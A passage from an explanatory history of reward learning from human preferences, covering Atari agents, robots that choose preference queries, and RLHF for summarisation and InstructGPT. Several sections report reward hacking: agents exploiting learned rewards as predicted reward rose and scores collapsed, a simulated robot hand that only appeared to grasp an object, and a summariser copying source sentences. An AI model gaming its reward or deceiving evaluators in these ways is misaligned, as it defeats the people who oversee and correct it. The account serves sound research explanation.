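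*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons can narrow down the reward function further than demonstrations can. A demonstration only shows that one trajectory is at least as good as others from the same starting point, while a comparison can rank any two. The proof concerns only what human feedback could reveal about the reward. In the Atari games, the demonstrations also led the agent to places it would never have reached by itself, and comparisons can't help with places that appear in no clip.

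Ibarz and colleagues also ran experiments with human annotators, who made mistakes in 5 to 10 per cent of their answers. The assumption that 10 per cent of answers are random was a reasonable guess, since it implies that 5 per cent are wrong. Mistakes at this rate made little difference except in Montezuma's Revenge.

Well-meant answers sometimes did harm. Annotators of Montezuma's Revenge marked down clips in which the character died, which the game doesn't penalise, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get a higher learned reward by dropping the ball and collecting an easy hit on the restart. The same kind of encouragement had helped in Enduro in 2017.

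### Why people have to keep answering

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the human comparisons at the start of training, some agents behaved bizarrely. In Pong, an agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. As the policy improved, it reached situations that the early clips didn't cover. Where the reward model overestimated the reward for a behaviour, reinforcement learning led the agent to do more of it.

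The reward model in this test may have had too little training data, so Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from their most successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. These models had been trained on all 6,800 answers and had already produced good players. Yet in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the original ones. The new agents' predicted reward kept rising while their game scores collapsed, a pattern now called over-optimisation.

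The original agents could also find loopholes, but annotators would see the resulting behaviour in new clips and rate it lower. With continuing feedback, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops in performance. Feedback can't correct a fault that people don't recognise, however, and OpenAI had already seen a simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

### How much human time it saved

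Christiano and colleagues estimated that a learned reward model cuts the human input needed by a factor of about a thousand. The figure depends on what one counts. An Atari agent practised for 50 million steps, or about 930 hours of play. The 5,500 pairs of clips add up to about 5 hours of footage, so people watched about 1/180 of the agent's play. A trainer who judged every step would have given 50 million answers instead of 5,500, or about 9,000 times as many.

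By these counts, human feedback became practical for systems that had seemed to need far too much of it. The team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had, in less than ten times as much human time, because the clips were so short. Five thousand answers took about five hours, which would cost around $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about $25. The researchers concluded that reducing the number of answers further would bring diminishing returns. That conclusion holds for simulators, where 930 hours of play take about a day, but a physical robot has to practise in real time.

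## 2017–2025: robots that choose which question to ask

The contractors who trained the Atari agents gave 5,500 answers per game. The owner of a household robot won't give nearly that many, and she can't hand the job to contractors if the robot is supposed to learn her own taste. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that picks up plates from a kitchen table. How fast it should move and how far it should stay from obstacles depend on who lives there. Because the robot had to learn from one user with little time, roboticists concentrated on asking useful questions and were willing to use a lot of computation to find them.

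### At most one bit

An answer to a question with two options gives a robot at most one bit of information, enough to halve a set of equally likely possibilities, no matter which question it asks. If the robot has to find five weights that can each take ten values, there are 100,000 possible combinations. Sixteen answers can distinguish at most 65,536 combinations, so the robot needs at least 17 answers, even if the person never makes a mistake.

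Real questions fall short of the bound for two reasons. If the program can already predict the answer, hearing it adds little. And if the person can't tell which trajectory is better, she guesses, and her guess gives no information about what she wants. The first method in this line of work addressed only one of these problems.

### Cutting away the wrong weights

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) wanted to learn how people would like a car to drive. Demonstrations aren't enough for this, because people can show only how they drive, which may not be how they want to be driven. Sadigh's dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), describes the method at length.

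As in most of the earlier work on robots, the reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer supplies, where w is the list of weights. The driving task had five features: closeness to the edges of the road, keeping to a lane, speed relative to the limit, heading, and closeness to another car.

The program starts by treating every list of weights within a ball of radius 1 as equally likely. It then shows a person two trajectories, A and B, that start from the same position in the same traffic. Each candidate list of weights gives A and B a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference into a probability that the person will choose A. If she does, the program multiplies the likelihood of each candidate by that probability. The multiplier is 0.73 for a candidate that scores A higher by 1 and 0.27 for one that scores A lower by 1. The question divides the ball in two through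 the centre, with the candidates that favour A on one side and those that favour B on the other. Choosing A makes the B side less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the person may have made a mistake.

The total amount that disappears is the volume removed. The program can't know in advance which answer it will get, so it looks for the question with the largest guaranteed removal:

maximise, over questions, min { E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }

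where E is the average over the remaining candidates. The average of 1 − P(A | w) is simply the probability that the person picks B. The program is therefore looking for the question whose answer it finds hardest to predict, and the most it can hope to remove is half.

Sadigh and colleagues constructed new questions, whereas earlier programs mostly chose them from a list. An optimiser adjusts the starting positions, the other car's movements and the two sequences of actions being compared until the minimum share of candidate reward functions that an answer would rule out stops growing. The questions can therefore include situations that rarely occur in recorded driving, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

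They tested the method on a simulated user who knew the true weights and always answered correctly. They measured alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the candidate weights and the true weights, which starts at 0 and is 1 when both point the same way. The method beat a version that picked traffic situations at random and showed the best trajectories for two plausible lists of weights. It also beat a version that searched a fixed set of questions. After 200 questions, its estimates were close to all five true weights.

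One further test helps to explain why constructing the questions mattered. When the programs could choose any difference in features, without having to find trajectories that produced it, choosing well still helped but constructing questions no longer did. A fixed list can quite densely cover the five numbers that make up such a difference, but not all the ways two cars might move.

In the study with people, each participant answered ten questions. The program started from a reference set of likely weights instead of the full ball. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, the driving produced by their own learned weights, by a slightly altered version of them and by a heavily altered one. They preferred the driving based on the learned weights. But most participants ended up with very similar weights, so the study didn't show that the method could adapt to an individual. Sadigh blamed the features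 and the simulator. The shared starting point may have contributed too, since ten answers carry at most ten bits and can't move the estimate very far.

The method chooses the best question one at a time, without planning ahead. It is guaranteed to remove 95 per cent as much volume as the best possible strategy if it asks about three times as many questions. The proof ignores errors from sampling and from the optimiser, and, more seriously, removing volume turned out to be the wrong aim.

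### Questions that nobody can answer

Bıyık and colleagues proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that showing identical options is always an optimal solution to the volume removal problem, although it teaches the robot nothing. If the program shows the same trajectory twice, every candidate predicts a 50 per cent chance of each answer. The formula then removes half the volume whichever answer the person gives, and no question can do better. But every candidate shrinks by the same factor, so their relative likelihoods stay the same.

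The method had worked in practice because its optimiser usually got stuck before it found this solution, but it still tended to choose pairs that were nearly identical. If the robot with the plates knows only that the preferred speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second, it may ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better. The answer would halve the range, but nobody can see the difference between the two speeds. A choice between 2 and 8 would split the range at about the same point, and someone who wants a slow robot could answer it easily.

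The remedy is to choose questions by information gain, the number of bits by which the answer is expected to reduce the uncertainty about the weights. It has a convenient form:

gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an answer with probability p it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit at 50 per cent and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew her weights exactly, which is how unsure she is herself. The best question is therefore one that she can answer confidently but whose answer the robot can't predict.

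If half the candidates give a 90 per cent chance of A on a question and the other half give 10 per cent, the robot expects A half the time overall, so the first term is 1 bit. Each candidate on its own leaves an uncertainty of 0.47 bits, so the gain is about 0.53 bits. The table compares this question with three others.

| What the candidates predict | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) | Guaranteed volume removed |
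|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give A 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Half give A 90%, half give A 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 50% |
| Half give A nearly 100%, half nearly 0% | 1 | about 0 | about 1 | about 50% |
| All give A 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 | 10% |

Volume removal rates the first three questions equally, although the first is worthless and the third is as good as a question can be. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method, which chose questions by disagreement, would also have skipped the first.

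Information gain is no harder to compute than volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues compared the two on an abstract mathematical system and three simulated tasks: driving, tossing an object into baskets, and reaching past obstacles with the arm of a Fetch, a wheeled robot. For each, they simulated 100 users, each defined by a random list of weights. Learning was faster with information gain in all four. Its questions also produced far fewer wrong answers than those chosen by volume removal, especially early on, and slightly fewer than random questions did. The questions chosen by volume removal were therefore harder than random ones.

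The paper also tested a third answer, "about equal". With the paper's settings, a person who sees two equally good trajectories gives this answer 46 per cent of the time. The option stops identical pairs from being the best solution. It improved volume removal, but information gain was still faster.

The researchers then tested the methods with people, 15 for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. Participants found the information gain questions easier on all three tasks. For driving and tossing, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart. When shown the best trajectory under each set of learned weights, they preferred the one from information gain on both of these tasks. The researchers skipped this comparison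 on the Fetch because finding the best trajectory for the arm took too much computation.

The result is fairly convincing for the choice between these two methods, but it shows less about ease in general. The formula estimates how sure a person is from the difference in scores alone, so it won't identify a pair that is hard to judge for another reason, such as trajectories that differ in six ways at once. The participants had also ranked the features in plain language before they began, to make their answers more consistent, which an ordinary user wouldn't do.

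A robot also needs a rule for when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues gave each question a penalty and subtracted it from the expected information gain. If every question has a penalty of 0.1 bits and the best one would gain only 0.08, the robot should stop. They proved that looking further ahead can't change this decision, because no later series of questions can gain more on average than the best single question does now. The penalty can also vary by question, and in one test they lowered it for pairs that differ mainly in one feature, which may be easier to interpret. Someone still has to decide how much information justifies taking a minute of the user's time.

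### Waiting for the robot to think of something

Choosing a question this carefully takes time because the program has to draw a new sample of candidate weights and run the optimiser again after every answer. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, measured an average of 79 seconds per question for the driving task and 189 seconds for a simulated swimming robot. A person answering 150 questions about driving would spend more than three hours waiting.

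They therefore had the program prepare ten questions at once, which cut the average time per question to about 5.5 seconds for driving and 4 seconds for swimming. At that rate, 150 driving questions take around 14 minutes. Preparing questions in batches also lets several people with similar tastes answer different questions at the same time.

The program has to pick the second question before it knows the answer to the first. If it simply picks the ten questions that are best individually, they are likely to be ten versions of the same question. It can't try every combination either, since even a shortlist of 200 questions contains about 2 × 10¹⁶ possible batches of ten. The most successful of the four shortcuts in the 2018 paper starts from such a shortlist, finds the two questions that are most alike, removes the less informative one, and repeats until ten are left.

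On an abstract mathematical system, choosing questions in batches took more answers than choosing them one at a time, but fewer than choosing them at random. On two of the other tasks, batches did better than single questions, even though the batch method works with less information. Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that the optimiser for single questions got stuck, whereas the batch method searched 500,000 pairs of trajectories generated in advance. They concede that this difference also makes the comparison of computing times somewhat unfair, since part of the speed-up comes from the pre-generated list.

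Their study again looked at how preferences differ between people, with ten participants answering 150 questions per task. For driving, the learned weights were again much alike. But one participant preferred a collision to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near misses and accepted them for the sake of speed. The cars were small coloured rectangles on a screen, which probably affected these judgments. Preferences divided clearly in the tossing task, which had a red basket and a green one. Three people wanted the red basket. Some wanted the green one but preferred the red to a miss, while others preferred a miss to the red because it was at least an attempt at the green. So the method can learn individual preferences when the features allow for them. It took about 70 answers to get sensible driving and about 100 for tossing, which is a lot to ask of a new robot owner.

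Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, switched from volume removal to information gain and replaced the shortcuts with a single calculation that balances informativeness against variety. It uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours sets of unlike items. For two questions i and j, the probability of picking them together is proportional to

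L_ii L_jj − L_ij²

where L_ii and L_jj grow with the information each question offers and L_ij with their similarity. If two questions both have L_ii = 1 and a similarity of 0.9, the result is 0.19. If their similarity is only 0.1, it is 0.99, so the second pair is about five times as likely. The program builds the batch by adding one question at a time, always the one that raises this quantity (in its version for larger sets) the most. Biyik and colleagues report that this performed best of their batch methods.

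### When a weighted sum isn't enough

All these methods find weights for features that someone has chosen, and a weighted sum can represent only simple preferences. If one feature is the height of a throw, the reward either always rises with height or always falls. It can't be highest at a medium height unless the designer supplied a feature for that.

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes only that similar inputs have similar outputs. The reward can therefore take almost any smooth shape. For each trajectory, the model gives an estimated score and a margin of uncertainty, which is narrow near trajectories the person has already compared and wide elsewhere. A program can use these margins to calculate a question's information gain, much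 as before.

In three simulated tasks and a user study, the Gaussian process model learned rewards that a weighted sum couldn't represent, using only actively chosen comparisons. But the number of answers it needs grows quickly with the number of features, because each answer mostly affects predictions for trajectories that resemble the two being compared. A weighted sum with five features has only five unknowns, and an answer about one pair of trajectories changes the predictions for every other pair. Refitting the Gaussian process also takes a lot of computation, which is one reason Biyik and colleagues give for asking questions in batches.

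### Showing first, then choosing

A demonstration can carry far more than one bit of information, because it singles out one trajectory from an enormous number. But it is likely to be clumsy, at least when a person has to steer a robot arm with seven joints. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, used demonstrations to get a rough estimate of the reward and comparisons to refine it.

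Their program treats a demonstration as evidence about the weights. Candidate weights that give the demonstration a high score become more likely, and a setting determines how skilled the program assumes the person to be. Suppose someone guides an arm to the spoon above the hot pan and makes a wide, jerky detour. The program can infer that distance from the pan probably matters, but a question is a better way to find out whether the person also likes jerky movement. The demonstration also improves the questions, because the program can ask about trajectories similar to it instead of flailing that no one would want.

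In simulation, this approach needed significantly fewer questions than comparisons alone. In a study with 15 people and a Fetch robot, participants rated the robot as better at learning what they wanted than one trained only on demonstrations, using inverse reinforcement learning. Because both robots learned from demonstrations, the study shows the value of adding questions, but the evidence that demonstrations help comes only from the simulations.

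Biyik and colleagues later noted that participants had also complained about the system's speed. The system generated its questions by volume removal, which made participants wait and produced near-identical pairs. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) combined demonstrations with information gain instead. It still collects demonstrations first and asks questions second, because the robot can aim its questions at whatever the demonstrations left open, whereas a demonstration is the same whatever the robot already knows.

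People can also compare the demonstrations. If someone ranks several poor attempts from worst to best, a reward model can learn what the better ones have more of, and may then give an even higher score to behaviour nobody has demonstrated. Imitation alone can't do this, because it trains the robot to reproduce the demonstrations.

### Reusing old practice

Tracking every plausible list of weights is feasible for five features but not for a neural network with thousands of parameters. For deep reward models, the larger gain in efficiency came from making better use of the robot's practice. The algorithms that trained the simulated robots in 2017 learned from the latest batch of behaviour and then discarded it. Discarding this data is tolerable in a simulator but very wasteful on a physical robot.

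Other algorithms store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, but this works poorly when the reward model keeps changing, because the stored scores come from old versions of it. PEBBLE, a method by Lee and colleagues, rescores the stored experience after each refit. The recorded states and actions stay valid because they don't depend on the reward model. If an early reward model gave the short path over the pan a high score and a later one gives it a low score, the arm can learn to avoid that path from the old recordings, without repeating it.

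The evidence for PEBBLE comes from simulated robots, and most of the answers came from a program, as is true of the field in general. In the 2018 tests of batches, for example, the artificial users made errors only on the abstract system. The artificial users in *Asking Easy Questions* made errors that exactly followed the choice formula the robot used to select its questions. That gives information gain an advantage it may not have with people.

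B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark, was designed to keep such experiments from overstating how well a method works. Some of its artificial annotators choose more randomly when two clips are similar in quality, some give the wrong answer at a fixed rate, some skip pairs in which nothing good happens, and some give more weight to the end of a clip than to the beginning. A method that works only with perfect annotators will do badly on these tests. The tests can't establish which of these errors real people make, or how often.

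### Getting more out of each comparison

When a question has two options and two possible answers, each answer carries at most one bit, however well a program chooses the question. Showing more options raises this limit, so choosing the best of four trajectories carries up to two bits. But the person has to watch four trajectories instead of two, so the maximum per trajectory is half a bit in both cases. With eight options, it falls to three eighths of a bit. Choosing the best from a larger set is therefore no more efficient if most of the person's time is spent watching.

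The maximum information per trajectory rises as a full ranking gets longer. A ranking of four trajectories carries up to 4.6 bits, or 1.15 per trajectory, and a ranking of eight carries up to 15.3 bits, or 1.9 per trajectory. But longer rankings also demand more of the person's memory, and the ordering of near-ties in the middle may be little better than guessing.

If a person prefers one group of five clips to another group of five, a program can turn her answer into 25 training pairs, but together they carry at most one bit of information because she made only one choice between two options. Comparing groups may still make sense when the clips in each group have something in common, because the shared feature is easier to see in five examples than in one, and the answer depends less on the peculiarities of a single clip.

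The most direct extension keeps two trajectories and replaces the two buttons with a slider. The person moves it all the way toward a trajectory she strongly prefers, and only a little if her preference is slight. An answer on a slider with 11 positions could carry up to about 3.5 bits, but the actual figure is lower because people don't place a slider very precisely. The program allows for this by assuming that the slider positions follow a bell curve around the true strength of preference. In a simulated driving task, slider answers led to better results than simple choices, and researchers tried the interface with people in two further studies.

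But a slider brings back some of the trouble with ratings, since two people with the same tastes may use it differently. The problem is smaller than with ratings because the person can see both trajectories. It may hardly matter for a robot with a single owner, if she uses the slider consistently. A slider still shows only how much better one trajectory was. To learn why, a robot has to ask about particular features or let its owner answer in words.

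## 2018–2022: language models adopt comparisons

Before comparisons became standard, programs that produce text learned from many kinds of human feedback. In 2019, Hancock and colleagues asked people what a chatbot should have said and trained it on their replies, while Jaques and colleagues inferred what people liked from implicit signs in their conversations. In machine translation, an e-commerce site collected 148,000 ratings of one to five stars for about 70,000 translated product titles. Training on these ratings gave disappointing results, and the researchers suspected the ratings were unreliable.

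### Ratings against pairs in translation

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler responded to this failure by testing which kind of question gets the most reliable answers. They had two programs translate sentences from German versions of TED talks into English and selected 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5, and 14 students chose the better one in each pair or stated no preference. A quarter of the items appeared twice to check whether each student answered consistently.

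The researchers also standardised each rating against that rater's average and spread, so that a 3 counts as high from someone who usually gives 2 and low from someone who usually gives 4. They trained one reward model on the standardised ratings and another on the pairs, using the Bradley–Terry formula as Christiano and colleagues had done for robots and games. They then used each reward model to train a translation program. In the table, an agreement of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. BLEU is an automatic score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation.

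| | Ratings | Standardised ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Agreement with oneself | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Ease, as judged by participants (1–10) | 4.8 | – | 5.7 |
| Correlation of the reward model with translation quality | – | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Gain in BLEU after training | – | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Participants found pairs slightly easier to judge and were more consistent with themselves, though with so few people the difference in consistency could be due to chance. Agreement between participants was no higher for pairs than for raw ratings, and it was highest for standardised ratings. Training on ratings also produced a better reward model and a better translation system. These results go against the usual argument for comparisons, at least for translation.

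The test of learning was slightly uneven, because the same translations gave 800 items to rate but only 400 pairs to compare. Ratings also did better when a program supplied both kinds of feedback, so human inconsistency can't be the whole explanation, and part of the advantage is that a rating carries more information than a choice. Both reward models were weak and needed about 90,000 automatically scored translations as extra training data to keep them from memorising the human judgments.

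### Choosing among four continuations

A team at OpenAI that included Christiano brought the 2017 method to a large language model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from GPT-2, a network with 774 million parameters that had learned to predict the next word of web pages. Annotators read a passage and picked the best of four continuations. They had to read the passage anyway, so the extra options cost relatively little time. The Bradley–Terry formula extends easily to four options:

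P(option 1 chosen) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))

The first two tasks were to continue a story in a happy or a vividly descriptive way. Annotators preferred the models trained on 5,000 choices per task to the original in 88 per cent of cases for happiness and 86 per cent for description. Training on 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement.

Summarising was harder. The researchers collected 60,000 choices for each of two sets of texts, news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit. Annotators preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time for Reddit and 84 per cent for news. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71 per cent of the time for Reddit and 98 per cent for news, skipping greetings and other preamble. Annotators slightly preferred an even simpler method, taking the first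 three sentences of the text.

A copied sentence is usually true to its source. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 of the model's Reddit summaries and 30 of its news summaries, and found 26 and 29 accurate. A version that first learned from human-written summaries copied much less, but only 11 of its Reddit summaries and 20 of its news summaries were accurate. The researchers instructed annotators to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, so copying may have been the easiest way for the model to be accurate. That doesn't explain why annotators preferred copied text to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some annotators worked quickly by checking whether a summary copied the source.

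Ziegler and colleagues failed to notice this in time because they collected judgments of fresh output while the model was training. Annotators had to return their answers quickly, and by the time the quality checks identified a careless worker, the reward model might already have learned from that worker's answers. The researchers recommended collecting answers in large batches and retraining between them.

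### Training the annotators

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) followed this advice and put much more work into training and managing annotators. They first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements. They then trained annotators on examples with known answers, paid them by the hour, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. Before seeing a Reddit post, annotators wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first. They then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was.

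People who guess agree half the time when there are two options and a quarter of the time when there are four, so raw agreement rates for the two cases aren't comparable. The numbers in brackets below correct for this by giving each rate's gain over guessing as a share of the largest possible gain. For the 2019 study, the table follows the paper's appendix, because the main text presents the annotators' figures as agreement between annotators and researchers.

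| Task | Options | Two annotators agree | Two researchers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy continuations, Ziegler and colleagues | 4 | 38% (0.17) | 62% (0.49) |
| Reddit summaries, Ziegler and colleagues | 4 | 46% (0.28) | 61% (0.48) |
| Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | 2 | 72% (0.44) | 73% (0.46) |

Researchers agreed with each other about as often in 2020 as in 2019, while the annotators' agreement rate rose almost to the same level. The two studies used different summaries, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the annotators' training worked. Researchers who discussed the summaries with each other agreed about 95 per cent of the time, so some of the remaining disagreement came from people applying different criteria.

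The final data set contained 64,832 comparisons. Annotators preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate human-written summaries. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons, correcting for the length of its summaries lowered the figure by about 5 points, to about 65 per cent.

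Beating the human-written summaries is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the 2019 copying model had done so by a wider margin. Reddit users had also written their summaries for readers who could see the whole post, while the annotators judged how well a summary would serve someone who couldn't. Two other results are more convincing. The researchers checked that the models weren't merely copying more or writing longer summaries, and annotators who scored individual qualities rated the summaries higher on accuracy, coverage and coherence than those of models that had only imitated.

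Stiennon and colleagues didn't test their method against a model trained to imitate excellent summaries that people had spent the same amount of time writing. The annotators' work took thousands of hours, and the team couldn't afford to collect those summaries as well. The study therefore doesn't show that comparisons are a better use of annotators' time than demonstrations.

### Three stages of training

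In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the procedure from summaries to almost any request. They applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with up to 175 billion parameters, and called the result InstructGPT. They trace the method to work on simulated robots and Atari games, so in this case it clearly spread from control problems to language.

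When researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more requests for stories. A model that has learned only to predict text may treat an instruction as the first item in a list. Training InstructGPT to follow instructions instead took three stages.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some of which came from OpenAI's customers and the rest from the contractors themselves. OpenAI then trained the model to predict these answers word by word.

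The second stage fits the reward model to contractors' rankings. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. If contractors ranked one set of answers per prompt, the data set contained about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

These pairs overlap heavily. A ranking of nine answers carries at most 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 separate choices could carry. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, each answer turned up in as many as eight of them, and the reward model began to memorise answers within a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, so that the network scores each answer only once per pass. The loss for a prompt x is the usual one for comparisons, averaged over its pairs:

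loss = −[1 / (K(K−1)/2)] Σ log σ(r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse))

The reward model was a copy of a fine-tuned language model, with the last layer changed to output a single number instead of predicting a word. It had 6 billion parameters because training with 175 billion parameters could be unstable. Comparisons don't determine where zero falls on the scale, so the researchers shifted all scores to make the contractors' own answers average 0.

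The third stage, reinforcement learning, needs no new human answers. The policy starts as the fine-tuned model from the first stage. It writes answers to 31,000 further prompts and receives one score for each whole answer. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one update, then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can repeat the last two stages with comparisons of the new policy's answers, although most of InstructGPT's comparisons involved answers from models that had been through only the first stage.

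### What each part of the objective prevents

In the third stage, the policy π maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

The first average is over prompts x and the policy's answers y, and the second is over ordinary text z from the original training data. The term π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π_SFT is the model after supervised fine-tuning. The constants β and γ weight the second and third terms.

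The first term, r(x, y), is the reward model's score, which pushes the policy beyond imitating demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning gives every word of a demonstration equal weight, so it can penalize a different synonym as heavily as an invented fact. Comparisons let annotators mark down the invented fact and ignore the synonym.

The second term penalises the policy for drifting from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives a certain answer once in a million attempts, and the new policy gives it once in a thousand. The logarithm of the ratio is 6.9, and multiplying it by β, which Stiennon and colleagues set to 0.05, gives a penalty of 0.35. In the Bradley–Terry model, when two answers differ in reward by 0.35, annotators prefer the higher-scoring one 59 per cent of the time. The policy can therefore change a great deal for a moderate gain in reward, but not for a negligible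 one. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the two models behave identically.

Without the penalty, the policy can move to text unlike anything the annotators judged, where the reward model's scores may be meaningless. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without it, using an automatic reward for positive sentiment, and the model wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The penalty also keeps the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time, since the starting model spreads its probability over many answers. Ziegler and colleagues took the idea from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues on music and dialogue.

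A programming error in one of the 2019 experiments showed how well the penalty preserves fluent language, whatever the reward. The error reversed the sign of the reward but in effect left the penalty working. The instructions told annotators to rate sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so overnight the model learned to write only that kind of text, though its sentences still read naturally.

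The third term helps preserve the abilities the policy gained earlier in training. After reinforcement learning with only the first two terms, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Continuing to train on ordinary text reversed most of these losses. Increasing β did not fully reverse them and lowered the reward considerably.

### InstructGPT and its annotators

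Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 model with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text provided, 21 per cent of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41 per cent of GPT-3's.

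Much of the gain over GPT-3 came from the demonstrations. To see what comparisons added, Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT against a model fine-tuned only on the demonstrations, and contractors preferred InstructGPT 73 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

About 40 contractors supplied the feedback used to train InstructGPT, and they agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons. To test whether the reward models had learned only these contractors' preferences, the researchers split the contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time, leaving out a different group each time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups with 72 per cent accuracy and those of contractors in the remaining group with 70 per cent. Contractors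 who had supplied no training data also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, by a similar margin to those who had.

That result shows that the model suits other contractors from the same agencies, who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that their own instructions also shaped the answers. For example, they told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims, and suspect this is why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions.

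### Separate questions about help and harm

Asking people only which answer is better hides conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness. If someone asks how to pick a lock, the more helpful answer may be the more harmful one. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors prioritize helpfulness when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. As a result, InstructGPT followed most harmful instructions.

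Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic collected two sets of comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Workers either chose the more helpful of two responses or tried to provoke the model into harmful ones and judged the responses for harm, according to *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper. A model trained on both sets was significantly less harmful than one trained only on the helpfulness comparisons.

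Bai and colleagues also retrained the reward models and policies about once a week on fresh comparisons, a compromise between the continuous collection of 2019 and a fixed data set. Their models improved on almost all the standard language tests, whereas InstructGPT's scores had fallen on some. They found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so doubling the gain in reward requires about four times the divergence.

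### Why pairs became standard

None of these projects addressed the finding that ratings work better than comparisons for translation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) objected that researchers had promoted pairwise preferences for summaries and language models without evaluating how reliable they were. This criticism is a little unfair, since both of OpenAI's papers on summaries report agreement rates, but neither includes a controlled test of pairwise preferences against ratings.

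Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI first asked annotators for ratings from 1 to 10, but came to prefer comparisons because the ratings were unreliable. Two good annotators often used the scale differently, and many scores clustered at 7 and 8, so a lazy worker could avoid detection by giving typical scores. Ratings also drifted during training because annotators adjusted their standards as the model changed.

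The drift may explain why this experience differed from the results of Kreutzer and colleagues. Their students rated a fixed set of translations, so one average per student was enough to standardise the scores. When the model keeps improving, a rater's average rises as the text improves but falls as their standards rise, and researchers can't separate the two effects from the scores alone. Someone who compares two answers to the same prompt applies the same standard to both, even if that standard has changed over time.

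Comparing pairs also suits a large and changing workforce. An annotator can contribute a few useful answers without the long record needed to calibrate her ratings, and the developer can check her work by counting how often she agrees with others. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. They still usually asked only one person per pair so that they could collect more pairs. Even low-confidence answers improved the reward model.

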